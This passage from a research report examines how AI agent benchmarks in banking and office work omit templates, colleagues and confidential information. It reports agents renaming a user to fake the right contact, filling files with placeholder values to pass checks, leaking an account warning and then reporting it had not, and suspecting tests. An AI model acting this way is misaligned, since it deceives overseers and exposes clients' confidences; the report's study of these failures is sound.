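A simple equation separates the two problems. Suppose that the right precedent raises an agent's success rate by *G* percentage points and that a wrong one lowers it by *L* points. If the agent uses the right precedent in a share *q* of its tasks and a wrong one in a share *w*, and works without a precedent in the rest, the effect of the archive is:

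*T* = *qG* − *wL*

If someone hands the agent the right template every time, *q* is 1, *w* is 0 and the effect is *G*. SkillsBench comes close to this situation, and its result for finance tasks suggests that *G* is about 14 points. *L* is harder to estimate, because the skills in SkillsBench were all relevant and carefully checked. The losses on 13 tasks came from good instructions that fitted the tasks badly, and an outdated merger model could do more damage.

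Suppose *L* is 20 points, an invented value, and the agent always reuses some earlier model. The archive then raises the agent's success rate by 7.2 points if it chooses the right model 80% of the time, but lowers it by 3 points if it does so only half the time. The archive helps only if the agent chooses correctly more than about 59% of the time. The equation leaves out the resources spent on the search, which would raise this threshold.

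An agent can do better by ignoring precedents it cannot verify, since this reduces *w*. A bank can also reduce *w* by deleting old versions or marking one workbook as current. Both make the archive more useful without adding information to it.

Researchers could measure these quantities for merger models by running the same BankerToolBench task in three versions: without a template workbook, with the right one, and with the right one hidden among 50 old workbooks. Comparing the first two results would show how much the template helps, and comparing the last two would show how much performance drops when the agent has to find it.

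### When are benchmark scores too low?

Omitting templates probably lowers scores most for work that follows a standard pattern. Merger models averaged 35.2 and capitalisation tables, which list who has funded a company, averaged 34.4. These were the lowest averages among the types of work that Lau and colleagues report separately. Both tasks are exacting, and a bank is likely to have a workbook for each. An agent that received a current workbook and kept its formulas intact would probably score higher. A template has less room to improve scores for identifying possible buyers of a company, which averaged 57.5, because the main difficulty is deciding which companies belong on the list.

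SkillsBench's 14 points for finance cannot simply be added to a BankerToolBench score, because SkillsBench counts tasks passed, while BankerToolBench gives partial credit for each criterion. BankerToolBench's requests also include some house conventions, so a template would add less to them than to a bare request.

Restoring the archive could lower scores if the agent had to search a large collection with many outdated files, or if the deal was unusual and the closest precedent did not fit. A less important reason scores could fall is that the rubric gives points for the layout in the request, so an agent that followed the bank's own workbook might lose points for a layout the bank would prefer. This would be a fault of the grading, and the benchmark's makers would have to rewrite the rubric to match the workbook.

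For a bank deploying an agent now, the evidence favours giving it one current template and a short note on when to use it, rather than the whole archive. In most offices, a colleague who remembers the earlier deals still has to choose that template.

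## What do colleagues and familiarity with the organisation contribute?

Colleagues help with more than finding the right template. Before starting a merger model, an analyst can ask the vice president what the client wants to see. Halfway through, someone at the next desk may notice that the share count is a year old. Later, the vice president reads the draft and sends it back with comments. A benchmark that allows one attempt removes all of this help.

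| When | What a colleague can do | What the agent has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | Explain the purpose, the format and what counts as finished | A fixed request that nobody will explain |
| During the work | Spot a wrong turn, supply a missing fact, repair a broken tool | Its own checks, so an early error can spoil every later step |
| After the first draft | Point out mistakes and let the author correct them | A final grade |

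People who have worked at an organisation for years need less help from colleagues than newcomers, because they already know its materials and history. This matters when comparing agents with people, because the people who supply a benchmark's human results are often newcomers, like the agents.

### Clarifying the request

An experiment in building engineering shows how much can depend on the request given to an AI agent. *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected eight projects that engineers had completed, such as calibrating a thermal model of a building and predicting its occupancy for the next day. Each engineer wrote a request as if handing the job to a colleague. An AI reviewer then checked whether seven things were clear, including the goal, the input data, the output files and the scoring method. It asked the engineer about anything vague or missing and used the answers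 to write a structured request. The researchers gave both versions to agents running six Claude and GPT models, each at three levels of reasoning effort.

On the seven projects that had two versions, the average score rose from 27 to 75 out of 100, and the share of attempts that met every passing threshold rose from 5% to 76%. Most of the engineers had experience building agents, but none of their original requests was complete. Completing a request took a median of 16 rounds of questions and 65 minutes of the engineer's time, still short compared with the 8 to 160 hours the projects had taken.

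The 48-point gain exaggerates how much the engineering improved. Three in ten of the reviewer's 361 questions concerned the scoring rubric, which would not exist in an office. In a project on collecting weather data, all nine attempts by Claude agents retrieved the right data but failed because they lacked coordinate columns, which the original request had not mentioned. A colleague who needed the coordinates would have asked for them and probably had them a few minutes later. The agents could not ask questions themselves, so the experiment measures how much the answers help, not whether an agent would notice that it needed them.

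Performance also fell when OpenAI tested GDPval with less context, but that test shortened complete prompts, whereas Jiang and colleagues started from what engineers had actually written. In a smaller test, reported in *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, Milsom (2025) wrote a loose and a specific version of each of 12 tasks for a wealth manager's assistant. Agents generally completed more of the work when the request spelled out details such as file locations and formats.

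BankerToolBench's long requests already include the answers to many such questions. In a bank, an agent given a one-line request by a busy managing director could do much worse than it did on the benchmark, unless it asked good questions or someone rewrote the request.

### Advice on how to do the job

Colleagues also suggest methods. For a third version of each *Buildrix* project, the engineers added whatever they thought would help an agent, such as recommended procedures, warnings about common mistakes and sample code. With this advice, the average score fell from 77 to 74, and the success rate fell from 79% to 68%. In 142 paired comparisons, the score was higher with the advice in 40, lower in 59 and the same in 43. The difference could be due to chance, especially as all the pairs come from the same eight projects, but there is no sign that the advice helped on average.

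One reason is that agents followed the advice too closely. In a project on modelling a heat pump, agents given the engineer's procedure followed it step by step in 15 of 18 attempts and reproduced the engineer's score of 94.4. In eleven attempts, agents instead examined the model's errors at each outdoor temperature. They discovered that the pump had a separate operating mode for cold weather, which the engineer's method had missed, and scored at least 99.5. In another project, advice that encouraged more elaborate models and checks cut the number of successful attempts from 12 to 6 out of 18.

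The content of the instructions may explain why these results differ from the gains in SkillsBench. The most useful expert instructions there supplied facts that agents lacked, whereas the structured requests in *Buildrix* already contained the essential requirements, so the engineers could mainly add advice on method. A colleague at a bank is likely to help an agent by telling it that the bank assumes a growth rate of 2%, but prescribing every step of the valuation may prevent the agent from finding a better way.

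### Help during the work

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, December 2024) was an early attempt to give agents colleagues. It sets 175 tasks in an invented software company with its own websites for code, documents, project management and chat. A language model plays the other employees, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. The requests are meant to be clear enough that the agent doesn't need clarification from the person who wrote them, but only colleagues know some of the necessary facts. For example, to arrange a meeting, the agent has to ask two employees when they are free, and finds that only Thursday suits both.

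One published run shows how a single failure can block the rest of a job. The agent had to manage a sprint, a short period of planned work, for a database project:

1. It moved the unfinished jobs to the next sprint (2 out of 2 points).
2. It notified the people responsible (1 out of 1).
3. It downloaded the code but could not run the script that measures how much of the code has been tested (1 out of 2).
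4. It did not produce the summary report (0 out of 2).
5. It therefore had no report to revise after comments from the project manager (0 out of 1).

The agent earned 4 of the 8 points. An unfinished task gets half credit for the points earned, so the agent's score was 0.5 × 4/8, or 25%. If a colleague had got the script running in step 3, the agent could have earned three more points. The project manager's only role in the task is to comment on the report, which is too late to help an agent that gets stuck before writing it.

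The best agent completed 24% of the tasks in the original results, and an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% in an updated version. Most models had difficulty with tasks that involved the chat system. In one, a simulated colleague named Alex advised the agent to introduce itself to Chen Xinyi next, but the agent treated the task as complete and never contacted her. In another, an agent could not find the person it was supposed to ask, so it renamed a different user to match that person's name.

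Faulty grading caused some of the failures. Inspect Evals' *The Agent Company*, a new implementation from May 2026, lists problems with many of the original scoring programs, including some that reject correct answers over small formatting differences.

The 30% is also far out of date. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) retested another office benchmark from 2024 and found that the best result had risen from 43% of tasks to 98%. Harmful mistakes, such as emailing the wrong person, had fallen from 26% of tasks to 1.9%. Other office work remains harder for agents. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 30 benchmarks, including seven on office work, one of which was *TheAgentCompany*. Office work was the most difficult of its five groups, even using the most successful agent for each task. Current agents would very probably complete far more than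 30% of the tasks in *TheAgentCompany*, but neither paper shows how well they now deal with colleagues.

*TheAgentCompany* also shows that adding colleagues to a benchmark can lower scores. If a designer removes facts from the request and gives them to a colleague, the agent has to realise that it needs those facts, find the right person and act on the reply. Scores should rise if the request stays complete and the colleague provides extra help. The effect of colleagues (*C* in the earlier equation) can therefore be positive or negative for the same agent, depending on how much the request leaves out. The simulated employees in later benchmarks pose the same design problem.

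Agents also differ in how well they work with people. *RealCLI* (2026) measured both task completion and collaboration on the same command-line tasks for 33 agent configurations. Strong task results did not imply good collaboration, and models with similar success rates collaborated in different ways. In *Kolab* (2026), a collection of screen recordings of professionals using agents, satisfaction with the collaboration was lower when the person and the agent worked in parallel more, possibly because this takes more coordination.

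### Reviewing drafts

BankerToolBench grades the first draft, which a bank would send back for revision. A study by the freelance marketplace Upwork gives some idea of how much difference feedback makes. According to VentureBeat, human feedback raised GPT-5's completion rate for engineering and architecture jobs from 30% to 50%. In writing, translation and marketing, completion rates rose by up to 17 percentage points per round of feedback.

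Part of such a gain can come from trying again, because an agent's results vary between runs even without comments. Upwork also earns its money from human freelancers, so it has an interest in showing that agents need them. Still, comments probably have some effect, because many of the faults in the Raytheon merger model, such as the typed-in net income, are easy to describe and quick to correct.

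Review only helps if the reviewer sees the fault. In *Buildrix*, several agents could not reach a simulator or data service they needed, so they filled the required files with placeholder values. Nine attempts at the weather project passed the format checks this way and scored 50. A manager who glanced at the files would have seen the right columns full of plausible numbers. As agents produce tidier work, reviewers have to spend more of their time checking sources and less checking layout, so using the agent saves less time.

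### People and agents on the same tasks

*CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people and agents working together on 165 tasks from GDPval, APEX-Agents and an earlier Mercor benchmark. The researchers recruited 93 workers in the United States through Upwork, gave them tasks from their own occupations and paid them $20 per task. In each of 386 sessions, they paired a worker at random with one of five agents. The worker could explain the request, step in during the work and review the result, so the study covers all three kinds of help but cannot separate their effects.

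An agent's average score could be misleading if it happened to get the better workers. Shao and colleagues therefore treat the score *y* of a session as a sum:

*y* = *s*ₐ + *s*ₕ + *ε*

Here *s*ₐ is the agent's skill, *s*ₕ is the worker's skill and *ε* is random variation. Suppose one worker scores 80 with agent X and 76 with agent Y, while another scores 60 with agent Y. The agents' averages are 80 and 68, a gap of 12 points, but the worker who used both scores only 4 points higher with X. The model attributes most of the other 8 points to the workers. It assumes that a worker's skill adds the same amount to the score with any agent, so it cannot detect someone who works especially well with one of them.

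The table compares three agents that people operate by typing commands. The two columns use different scales, so only the ranking within each column is meaningful.

| Agent | Score when working alone | Rating when working with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 79.4 | 69.6 |
| Codex | 78.0 | 71.3 |
| Claude Code | 77.2 | 74.8 |

The order is reversed. The scores for working alone are close enough that small changes could reorder them, but a buyer would still have had no reason to expect from them that Claude Code would be the best partner. Claude Cowork, which uses the same model as Claude Code but has a graphical interface, had the highest rating of all five agents, at 76.7. An interface makes little difference to an agent that works alone, so a benchmark without people cannot measure its value. But the ratings are only moderately stable. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the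 sessions, Claude Cowork came first 71% of the time.

The workers mattered at least as much as the agents. Shao and colleagues also ran the agents alone on the same tasks, with instructions written by an AI researcher. Teams with workers from the most skilled quarter beat the agent alone 74% of the time, compared with 27% for teams with workers from the least skilled quarter. The real difference is probably smaller, because the researchers estimated each worker's skill from the same sessions, about four per person. A worker who was lucky in those sessions would be rated as more skilled and would also have beaten the agent more often.

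The number of messages a worker sent had no clear relationship with the result. The number of good AI habits the researchers observed was clearly related to the result, with a correlation of 0.26, but it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores. A colleague can clearly make an agent's work worse as well as better, and it is hard to predict which.

These workers could not contribute what a bank's own staff would know. They had nearly ten years of experience in their occupation on average, but not in the organisation that the task described. At $20 per task, they also had little reason to spend hours checking. A vice president who knows the client would probably add more, though the study does not measure how much.

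### Insiders and outsiders

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, has measured what familiarity is worth to people. Most of its work concerns the time horizon, a way of expressing an agent's ability as the length of the tasks it can do. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks, records how long they take and then tests agents on the same tasks. It fits a curve that can be written as:

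Probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If *H* is two hours and *b* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person 30 minutes. The horizon describes task difficulty, not how long the agent works.

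A time horizon describes an employee's work only if the people timed on the tasks know the work as well as an employee does. In its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR tested the effect of this knowledge using issues (reported faults and requested changes) from one of its own code repositories. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve them as the people who maintained the code. Agents' success on these issues matched their time horizons only when METR used the contractors' times as the measure of task length.

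The comparison covered only five issues, so the range of 5 to 18 is a rough guide. Familiarity may not explain the whole difference, because METR selects its staff carefully and they may be better at this kind of work. But differences in general skill among experienced professionals are unlikely to account for a factor of five or more.

The result changes what a long time horizon means. The longest horizon that METR considers reliable with its current tasks is 16 hours. On work like the five issues, a task that takes a contractor 16 hours would take a maintainer between 53 minutes and 3.2 hours. This conversion does not apply to METR's standard tasks, which need so little background that a maintainer would have much less of an advantage.

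METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. It notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with the code. METR gives other reasons for caution, including that agents score substantially lower when their work is graded as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

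*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* goes further and argues that METR is measuring the wrong thing. Most software development depends on context, so a forecast of when AI will automate it should compare agents with people who have that context. The objection is sound for a company that wants to replace an experienced employee, but METR's comparison is the right one for a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer.

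BankerToolBench raises a similar question because its five-hour average is the time bankers took with the benchmark's tools rather than their own bank's workbooks and archives. An analyst who had built a merger model for the same client a month earlier might need much less time. An agent that matches the benchmark's human solutions has therefore matched a capable banker in an unfamiliar setting, which is a lower standard than matching the person who usually does the job.

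### How well does human performance travel?

Larger studies of people also find that performance depends partly on where they work. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano examined heart surgeons who operated at several hospitals during the same period. Surgeons' results at a hospital improved with the number of operations they had recently performed there, but not significantly with the number performed elsewhere. Because the same person worked in different places, general skill cannot explain the pattern.

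*Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), by Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda, found a similar effect among investment banks' star analysts, who write research on listed companies for investors. Those who changed employers performed worse straight away, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was largest among analysts who moved alone or to a weaker firm. Analysts who took their team with them showed no significant decline, which suggests that losing colleagues was an important reason for the others' decline. The study measured performance with a ranking based on investors' votes, so some of the decline may reflect lost visibility instead of worse research.

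Neither study provides a number that applies to agents. But if experienced surgeons and analysts lose something when they move to a new institution, a test that places every agent in an unfamiliar institution will miss whatever an agent could gain by staying in one place.

### Could agents catch up by reading?

The machine-learning researcher Samuel Albanie thinks that agents could gain a great deal. In a response to METR's 2025 paper, Albanie described a "context overhang", meaning useful information that organisations already have but do not yet give to their agents. The argument has five steps:

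1. People work much faster on tasks that depend on context once they know the project, as METR's contractors and maintainers show.
2. Models can read far faster than people, but agents do not receive what a new employee would see, such as chat threads, emails, plans and records of meetings.
3. Once agents receive this information, they will gain most of the advantage that people get from learning the job.
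4. Many long and valuable tasks depend on context.
5. METR's trend comes from tasks that need little context, so it will underestimate how quickly agents improve at longer, more typical work.

Albanie expected a sharp rise in time horizons followed by slower growth, because the most useful sources would come first. An agent might eventually know a project better than any employee, since no person reads 10,000 emails and 100,000 chat threads before starting work.

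A prediction market that Albanie set up on the next doubling of the time horizon resolved to "yes" after METR tested OpenAI's o3 model. This supports the forecast of faster progress but not the explanation for it, because o3 improved on self-contained tasks that still required little context and gave it no access to a company's emails.

The third step is the weakest, because much of what insiders know was never written down. Albanie supports the fourth step with a statement in METR's own research that most engineering work refers to prior context that "may not be easy to compactly describe". But context that is hard to describe is also hard to put into a file for an agent. A maintainer may remember that a tempting fix failed two years ago, and an analyst may know that a client's finance director dislikes a certain layout, even if neither fact appears in any message.

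Written context also has to be useful once the agent has it. In *Buildrix*, engineers wrote down what they thought an agent should know, but their notes did not help on average. Agents can also fail to find the right file or pick an outdated one, as they did in the large workspaces of Workspace-Bench. But agents can now search much more material than when Albanie made the argument, and meeting recordings capture some of what people used to keep in their heads. An agent that works in one place long enough could also build up its own knowledge from the corrections it receives.

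Researchers could test the third step by repeating METR's comparison with two groups of agents, giving one only the code and the other the maintainers' chats, old issues and notes as well. The difference in results would show how much of the insiders' advantage comes from knowledge that is written down. To measure what experience adds, they could use the design of *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), in which agents work through a series of finance tasks and receive feedback on each one. The testers let the agent keep what it has learned in one condition and reset it before every task in the other. A normal benchmark includes only the condition with resets, although a bank would want an agent that keeps what it has learned.

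Albanie gives two practical reasons why agents lack this information: much of it is in formats designed for people, and sharing it creates security risks. Better software can solve the format problem. Security is a more serious obstacle in a bank than in most software teams, because the emails from which an agent would learn how a client likes to work also contain details of that client's unannounced deals.

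## What changes when the work involves confidential information?

A banker selling a company usually knows the lowest price its owner would accept. The figure helps the banker decide which buyers to approach, but it must not appear in anything those buyers read. Leaving confidential material out of a benchmark therefore removes both information that an agent could use and the duty to keep that information from the wrong people. The missing information can make a task harder than it would be in live work, while the missing duty makes it easier. The *K* in the earlier equation is the effect of the missing duty.

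### What professionals have to protect

Four duties come up often in professional work:

- Legal privilege protects a client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer from disclosure in court. If an agent attaches the lawyer's advice to an email to the other side, the client may lose that protection.
- Inside information is unpublished information that would probably move a listed company's share price. A banker who knows that a takeover bid is coming may not buy the shares or tip off someone who might.
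- Information barriers separate teams within one bank, so that its traders do not learn what its mergers team knows about clients' plans.
- Data protection rules limit the use of personal data to what a purpose requires. The buyer of a company may need to know its total wage bill, but rarely an employee's medical history.

*Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of a breach. A sales trader asks the bank's internal AI tool to summarise the bank's recent activity involving a listed company. The tool replies that the mergers team expects to sign a deal to sell the company next Wednesday. Nobody has attacked the tool, and everything in the reply may be true. If it is, a grader that checked only accuracy would give the reply full marks despite the breach.

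BankerToolBench's "Risk & Compliance" grading category covers the risks, caveats and legal disclaimers in the finished document, but not whether the agent kept information confidential. Lau and colleagues state that they exclude confidential deal information, so the lack of a confidentiality check is a limit of the benchmark's scope rather than a flaw in its grading.

### What agents pass on and what they withhold

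*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether agents give recipients the information they need without revealing what they should not see. The test builds on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that whether it is appropriate to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns and on what terms it is shared. For example, an employee's salary belongs in an email to payroll but not in one to a client.

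The benchmark has 125 invented workplace cases, divided equally between five directions of information flow: up to a manager, down to staff, sideways to a colleague of the same rank, diagonally across the organisation, and out to an external party. The agent searches simulated emails, chats and documents that contain four essential and four sensitive items, and then sends a message. A model judge checks which items the message reveals. There are three measures:

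- Leakage is the share of sensitive items that the agent reveals.
- The violation rate is the share of cases in which it reveals at least one.
- Conveyance is the share of essential items that it passes on.

In one example, a data scientist asks the head of department for a larger computing budget. The agent's email includes three of the four essential items, so conveyance is 75%, but it also mentions that the team plays games when the computers are down. Leakage is therefore 25%, and the case counts as a violation.

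The table shows the averages for five of the nine models.

| Model | Leakage (%) | Violation rate (%) | Conveyance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1 | 15.8 | 53.1 |
| GPT-4o | 8.8 | 21.3 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.2 | 27.8 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.1 | 25.9 | 94.6 |
| Grok-3 | 26.7 | 50.9 | 95.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked least, but it also left out nearly half of what the recipients needed. Across models and directions, agents that conveyed more also tended to leak more, with a correlation of 0.40. But GPT-4.1 conveyed almost as much as Grok-3 with about half as many violations, so this trade-off is not inevitable.

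Sensitive and essential information are often in the same document. In one case, an agent negotiating an office lease offered the landlord $50 per square foot, then added that the company's maximum was $52 and that it would walk away at $54. On 20,000 square feet, the $2 between the offer and the maximum is worth $40,000 a year to the landlord. These limits were also in the draft term sheet that the agent needed for its offer, so it could not have avoided the problem by ignoring one file.

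Agents leaked more to managers than to junior staff, and generally less to outsiders than to people inside the company. GPT-5's violation rate was 36% in messages to managers and 17% in messages to outsiders. This suggests that agents distinguish to some extent between insiders and outsiders, but that is little help in a bank, where some of the most important barriers to sharing information are internal.

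Agents leaked more when documents were longer and when users asked them to be thorough. GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled when users listed the information to draw on. In one example of this, the user tells the agent to mention confidential discussions about a colleague's performance in a message to that colleague. The result therefore depends partly on whether an agent should overrule its user, and employers may disagree about that.

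The absolute rates are uncertain. The judge disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 43 items in a sample, and in 38 of these it had missed a leak, so true leakage is probably higher than reported. However, individual annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels of what was sensitive only 82.5% to 95% of the time, so some of the "leaks" are things a reasonable employee might share. Every case also contains several secrets, so the rates do not measure how often an agent would leak in a normal day's email.

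### The cost of caution

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. When Fu and colleagues told GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information, its violation rate fell from 27.8% to 21.3%, but conveyance also fell, from 93.0% to 81.0%. Asking it to consider the recipient's role and the suitability of each item worked slightly better overall, with a violation rate of 22.1% and conveyance of 84.9%. More reasoning effort made little difference, and larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones.

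In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) found a similar drawback in customer service. They set up two fictional companies in the customer-management software made by their employer, Salesforce. Agents received ordinary tasks along with requests they should have refused, for other customers' details, internal figures and unpublished rules. With standard instructions, none of the nine models refused more than 3% of these requests.

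The researchers then added an explicit instruction to decline such requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate rose from 0.4% to 24.2%, while its success rate on ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. GPT-4o-mini refused 62.9% of the requests, but it completed only 8.5% of ordinary tasks with or without the instruction. The instruction was less effective in longer conversations, where GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate was 47.9%.

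The near-zero rates under standard instructions may partly reflect uncertainty about who was asking. Some of the forbidden requests, such as questions about how long sales take, are ordinary when an employee makes them. A human assistant would usually know whether the person asking was a colleague or a customer.

The models in both studies are old, but not all newer models do better. *Capable but Careless* (2026) reports leakage rates for 15 models that operate a computer, ranging from 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 refused only 1.7% of the tasks, so refusals do not explain its low rate. Kimi K2.6 refused 22.2% and leaked information in 62.4% of all tasks, or about 80% of those it attempted.

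### Correct work that breaks a confidence

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested whether AI agents accidentally leak data during everyday tasks. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (June 2026), describe 12 tasks, including welcoming new employees, handling refunds and writing help pages. Each institute designed six tasks, then used its own software to run three unnamed models ten times on all 12. Both graded correctness separately from data handling.

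In one task, the agent schedules a meeting with another company and sends the participants a summary of the previous meeting. The notes it summarises also contain a reminder to consider suing that company for breach of contract. To succeed, the agent has to send the reminder to its own side and keep it out of everything the other company receives.

The table shows the Singapore institute's runs. A run is "correct" if it meets every criterion for the task itself, and "correct and safe" if it also meets every criterion for data handling.

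| Tasks | Model | Correct (%) | Correct and safe (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 38.3 | 16.7 | 21.7 |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3 | 58.3 | 0 |
| Singapore's six | C | 50.0 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| South Korea's six | A | 71.4 | 21.4 | 50.0 |
| South Korea's six | B | 74.5 | 36.4 | 38.2 |
| South Korea's six | C | 65.4 | 19.2 | 46.2 |

The last column roughly measures *K* for these tasks, because it shows how many successful runs become failures once confidentiality counts. On South Korea's tasks, models A and B were about equally good on correctness alone, but model B succeeded far more often when data handling was included. Model B's results on Singapore's tasks also show that an agent can do the work without giving up any safety.

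These differences would be smaller in work with fewer secrets. A run also counts as unsafe if it breaks a single rule, even a fairly minor one such as the rule to mask part of a phone number. The results also depend on the test software. On the same six Singapore tasks, model B was correct and safe in 58.3% of the Singapore institute's runs but 35.0% of the South Korean institute's.

An agent that never sends an email cannot leak confidential information in it, so an incompetent agent can seem discreet. The institutes therefore left out any safety criterion that the agent had no chance to break. In the South Korean institute's runs of its own tasks, this excluded 19.1% of the criteria for model C and 4.6% for model A.

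Agents sometimes broke rules they knew. One agent handling a refund noted that it must not tell the customer about internal warnings on the account. It then told the customer that the account had a "critical" risk level and a "flagged" status, and afterwards reported that it had not revealed the warnings. A manager who read only that report would have believed that the agent had followed the rule.

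### Working with restricted access

A bank can prevent some leaks by denying the agent access to confidential information. *Generative AI on Wall Street* recommends that AI tools follow a bank's existing barriers, so that a trader's tool cannot search the mergers team's files. This would have prevented the leak to the sales trader, but not the leak to the landlord, because there the agent needed the term sheet to make an offer.

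Restricting access also removes useful context. Suppose a bank has 400 old merger models, but an agent working for one client may open only 40 of them. The best precedent may be among the other 360, and a colleague who knows it may not be allowed to describe it. If the agent learns from corrections, what it learned on one client's deal could also reach a competitor. The bank might have to erase the agent's memory after every deal, much as a benchmark does between tasks. Confidentiality can therefore cancel part of the benefit of archives, colleagues and experience, which is one of the interactions that *I* covers in the earlier equation.

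Where access rules matter, reading a file can be a breach even if the agent never mentions its contents. CI-Work examines only the final message, so it would not detect this. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research, notes that data can leak at any step, through searches, tools, memory or messages between agents. Every benchmark it covers tests only one of these routes. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) checks both what agents acquire and what they disclose. In 44 of its cases, the sensitive text is explicitly marked as confidential, and only three of ten agents leaked less in these cases than in the others. The marked cases may differ in other ways, but a bank should not assume that marking a document "confidential" will be enough.

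An agent could score 95 on BankerToolBench and still be unusable for confidential work. Nobody can reliably take back an email that revealed a takeover bid the way a reviewer can correct a faulty formula in a draft. If each message had an independent 1% chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak in 100 messages would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A banker could approve every message before it goes out, but that would use up some of the time the agent saves.

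### Invented secrets

CI-Work, CRMArena-Pro and the two institutes' tests all use invented secrets, so a leak harms nobody. Agents may notice that the secrets are invented. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), which describes an earlier round of testing with different models, explains that agents in older tests tended to assume the situation was artificial when they saw obviously fake details, such as the address bob@example.com. The institutes therefore used more realistic names, websites and data.

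In the June results, agents rarely mentioned being in a test, and did so only when booking flights. One agent had trouble with a payment card, decided that the website was a demonstration and looked for a test payment button. Another could not open the booking site and decided to create a mock reservation because it was in a "demo/test environment". Reviewers could detect only the suspicions that agents stated. An agent that thinks a secret is fake might handle it carelessly, as these agents did with the bookings, or more carefully because it expects someone to grade it. The results could therefore understate or overstate how carefully agents handle real secrets.

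Lau and colleagues say they left confidential and personal data out of BankerToolBench because datasets without such data are safe to use for training and evaluating models. This is a strong reason to exclude real secrets, because once people have downloaded a client's files, nobody can withdraw them, and a model trained on them might repeat their contents to a competitor. Removing names may not be enough, because the size, date and industry of a deal can identify it. The argument about training matters less for BankerToolBench itself, since Lau and colleagues ask developers not to train models on it.

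But their reason does not rule out invented secrets. The designers could put a made-up memo about another client's deal in the Raytheon folder and check that nothing from it appears in the merger model. They would also have to change the scoring, because revealing the other client's deal would otherwise count as only one failed criterion among many.

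## Do benchmark scores agree with results in live work?

Measuring the separate effects of data, templates, colleagues and confidentiality is slow, and most of these effects are still unknown for banking. A faster approach is to compare benchmark scores directly with results in live work. If agents with higher scores also do better on the job, the benchmark has predictive validity, whatever it leaves out. Psychologists count predictive validity as a form of criterion validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes as a correlation between a score and an outside measure of the ability in question.

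### Work-sample tests for people

Employers have long tested people in a similar way with work-sample tests, in which an applicant does part of the job under controlled conditions. A mechanic might repair an engine, and an analyst might build a small valuation model. Psychologists check these tests by correlating people's scores with their performance at work, usually as rated by a supervisor.

*A Meta-Analysis of Work Sample Test Validity* (2005), by Philip Roth, Philip Bobko and Lynn McFarland, combined many of these studies and found an average correlation of 0.33 after correcting for errors in the performance ratings, well below the 0.54 in an earlier review. If scores and performance both follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.33 means that someone who scores above the median has about a 61% chance of performing above the median at work, compared with 50% if scores and performance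 were unrelated. So even tests built from the job's own tasks predict performance only moderately well.

The figure for agents could be higher or lower. Agents differ more than the applicants an employer would normally consider, and a wide spread makes a correlation easier to find. GPT-5.4, for example, scored about twice as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro on BankerToolBench. But a bank would choose between the two or three leading agents, and scores may be much less useful for telling those apart.

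### Why there is so little data on agents

A direct study would run agents on a benchmark, give each a random share of a bank's real requests, and record how often a vice president accepted the work. It would need many agents because with only nine, the number in the April test of BankerToolBench, any correlation below about 0.67 could be due to chance. The bank would also have to use weak agents for real work, which it has little reason to do.

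Companies that have live results often have no benchmark scores to compare them with. In the case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of the deployed agents had no benchmark. Their developers relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions. Five teams had built their own benchmarks, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets, but these were too specific to reuse elsewhere. Even a before-and-after comparison can be difficult. One human resources agent replaced a mixture of staff procedures and older software, so there was no single earlier system to measure it against.

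*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging benchmarks by how well their rankings predict rankings on tasks outside the original set. The paper acknowledges that this proposal still needs testing. Even if the rankings on two sets of test tasks agreed, that would not show whether either ranking holds in an office. Kane calls this step from test results to real work extrapolation.

Caban tries to estimate a benchmark's validity indirectly, by multiplying the shares that survive task creation, user simulation and grading. If these stages preserve 70%, 80% and 75%, no more than 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% remains. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb and could not estimate the grading share for any of the benchmarks examined. Even a reliable estimate would not show whether agents do better or worse in live work than their scores suggest.

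### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Software offers the best direct comparison, because maintainers of public projects regularly decide which changes to accept. As Hua and colleagues point out, SWE-bench Verified relies on automatic tests and leaves out the code review that would normally follow. A METR study published in March 2026 added that review to code that agents had written for the benchmark.

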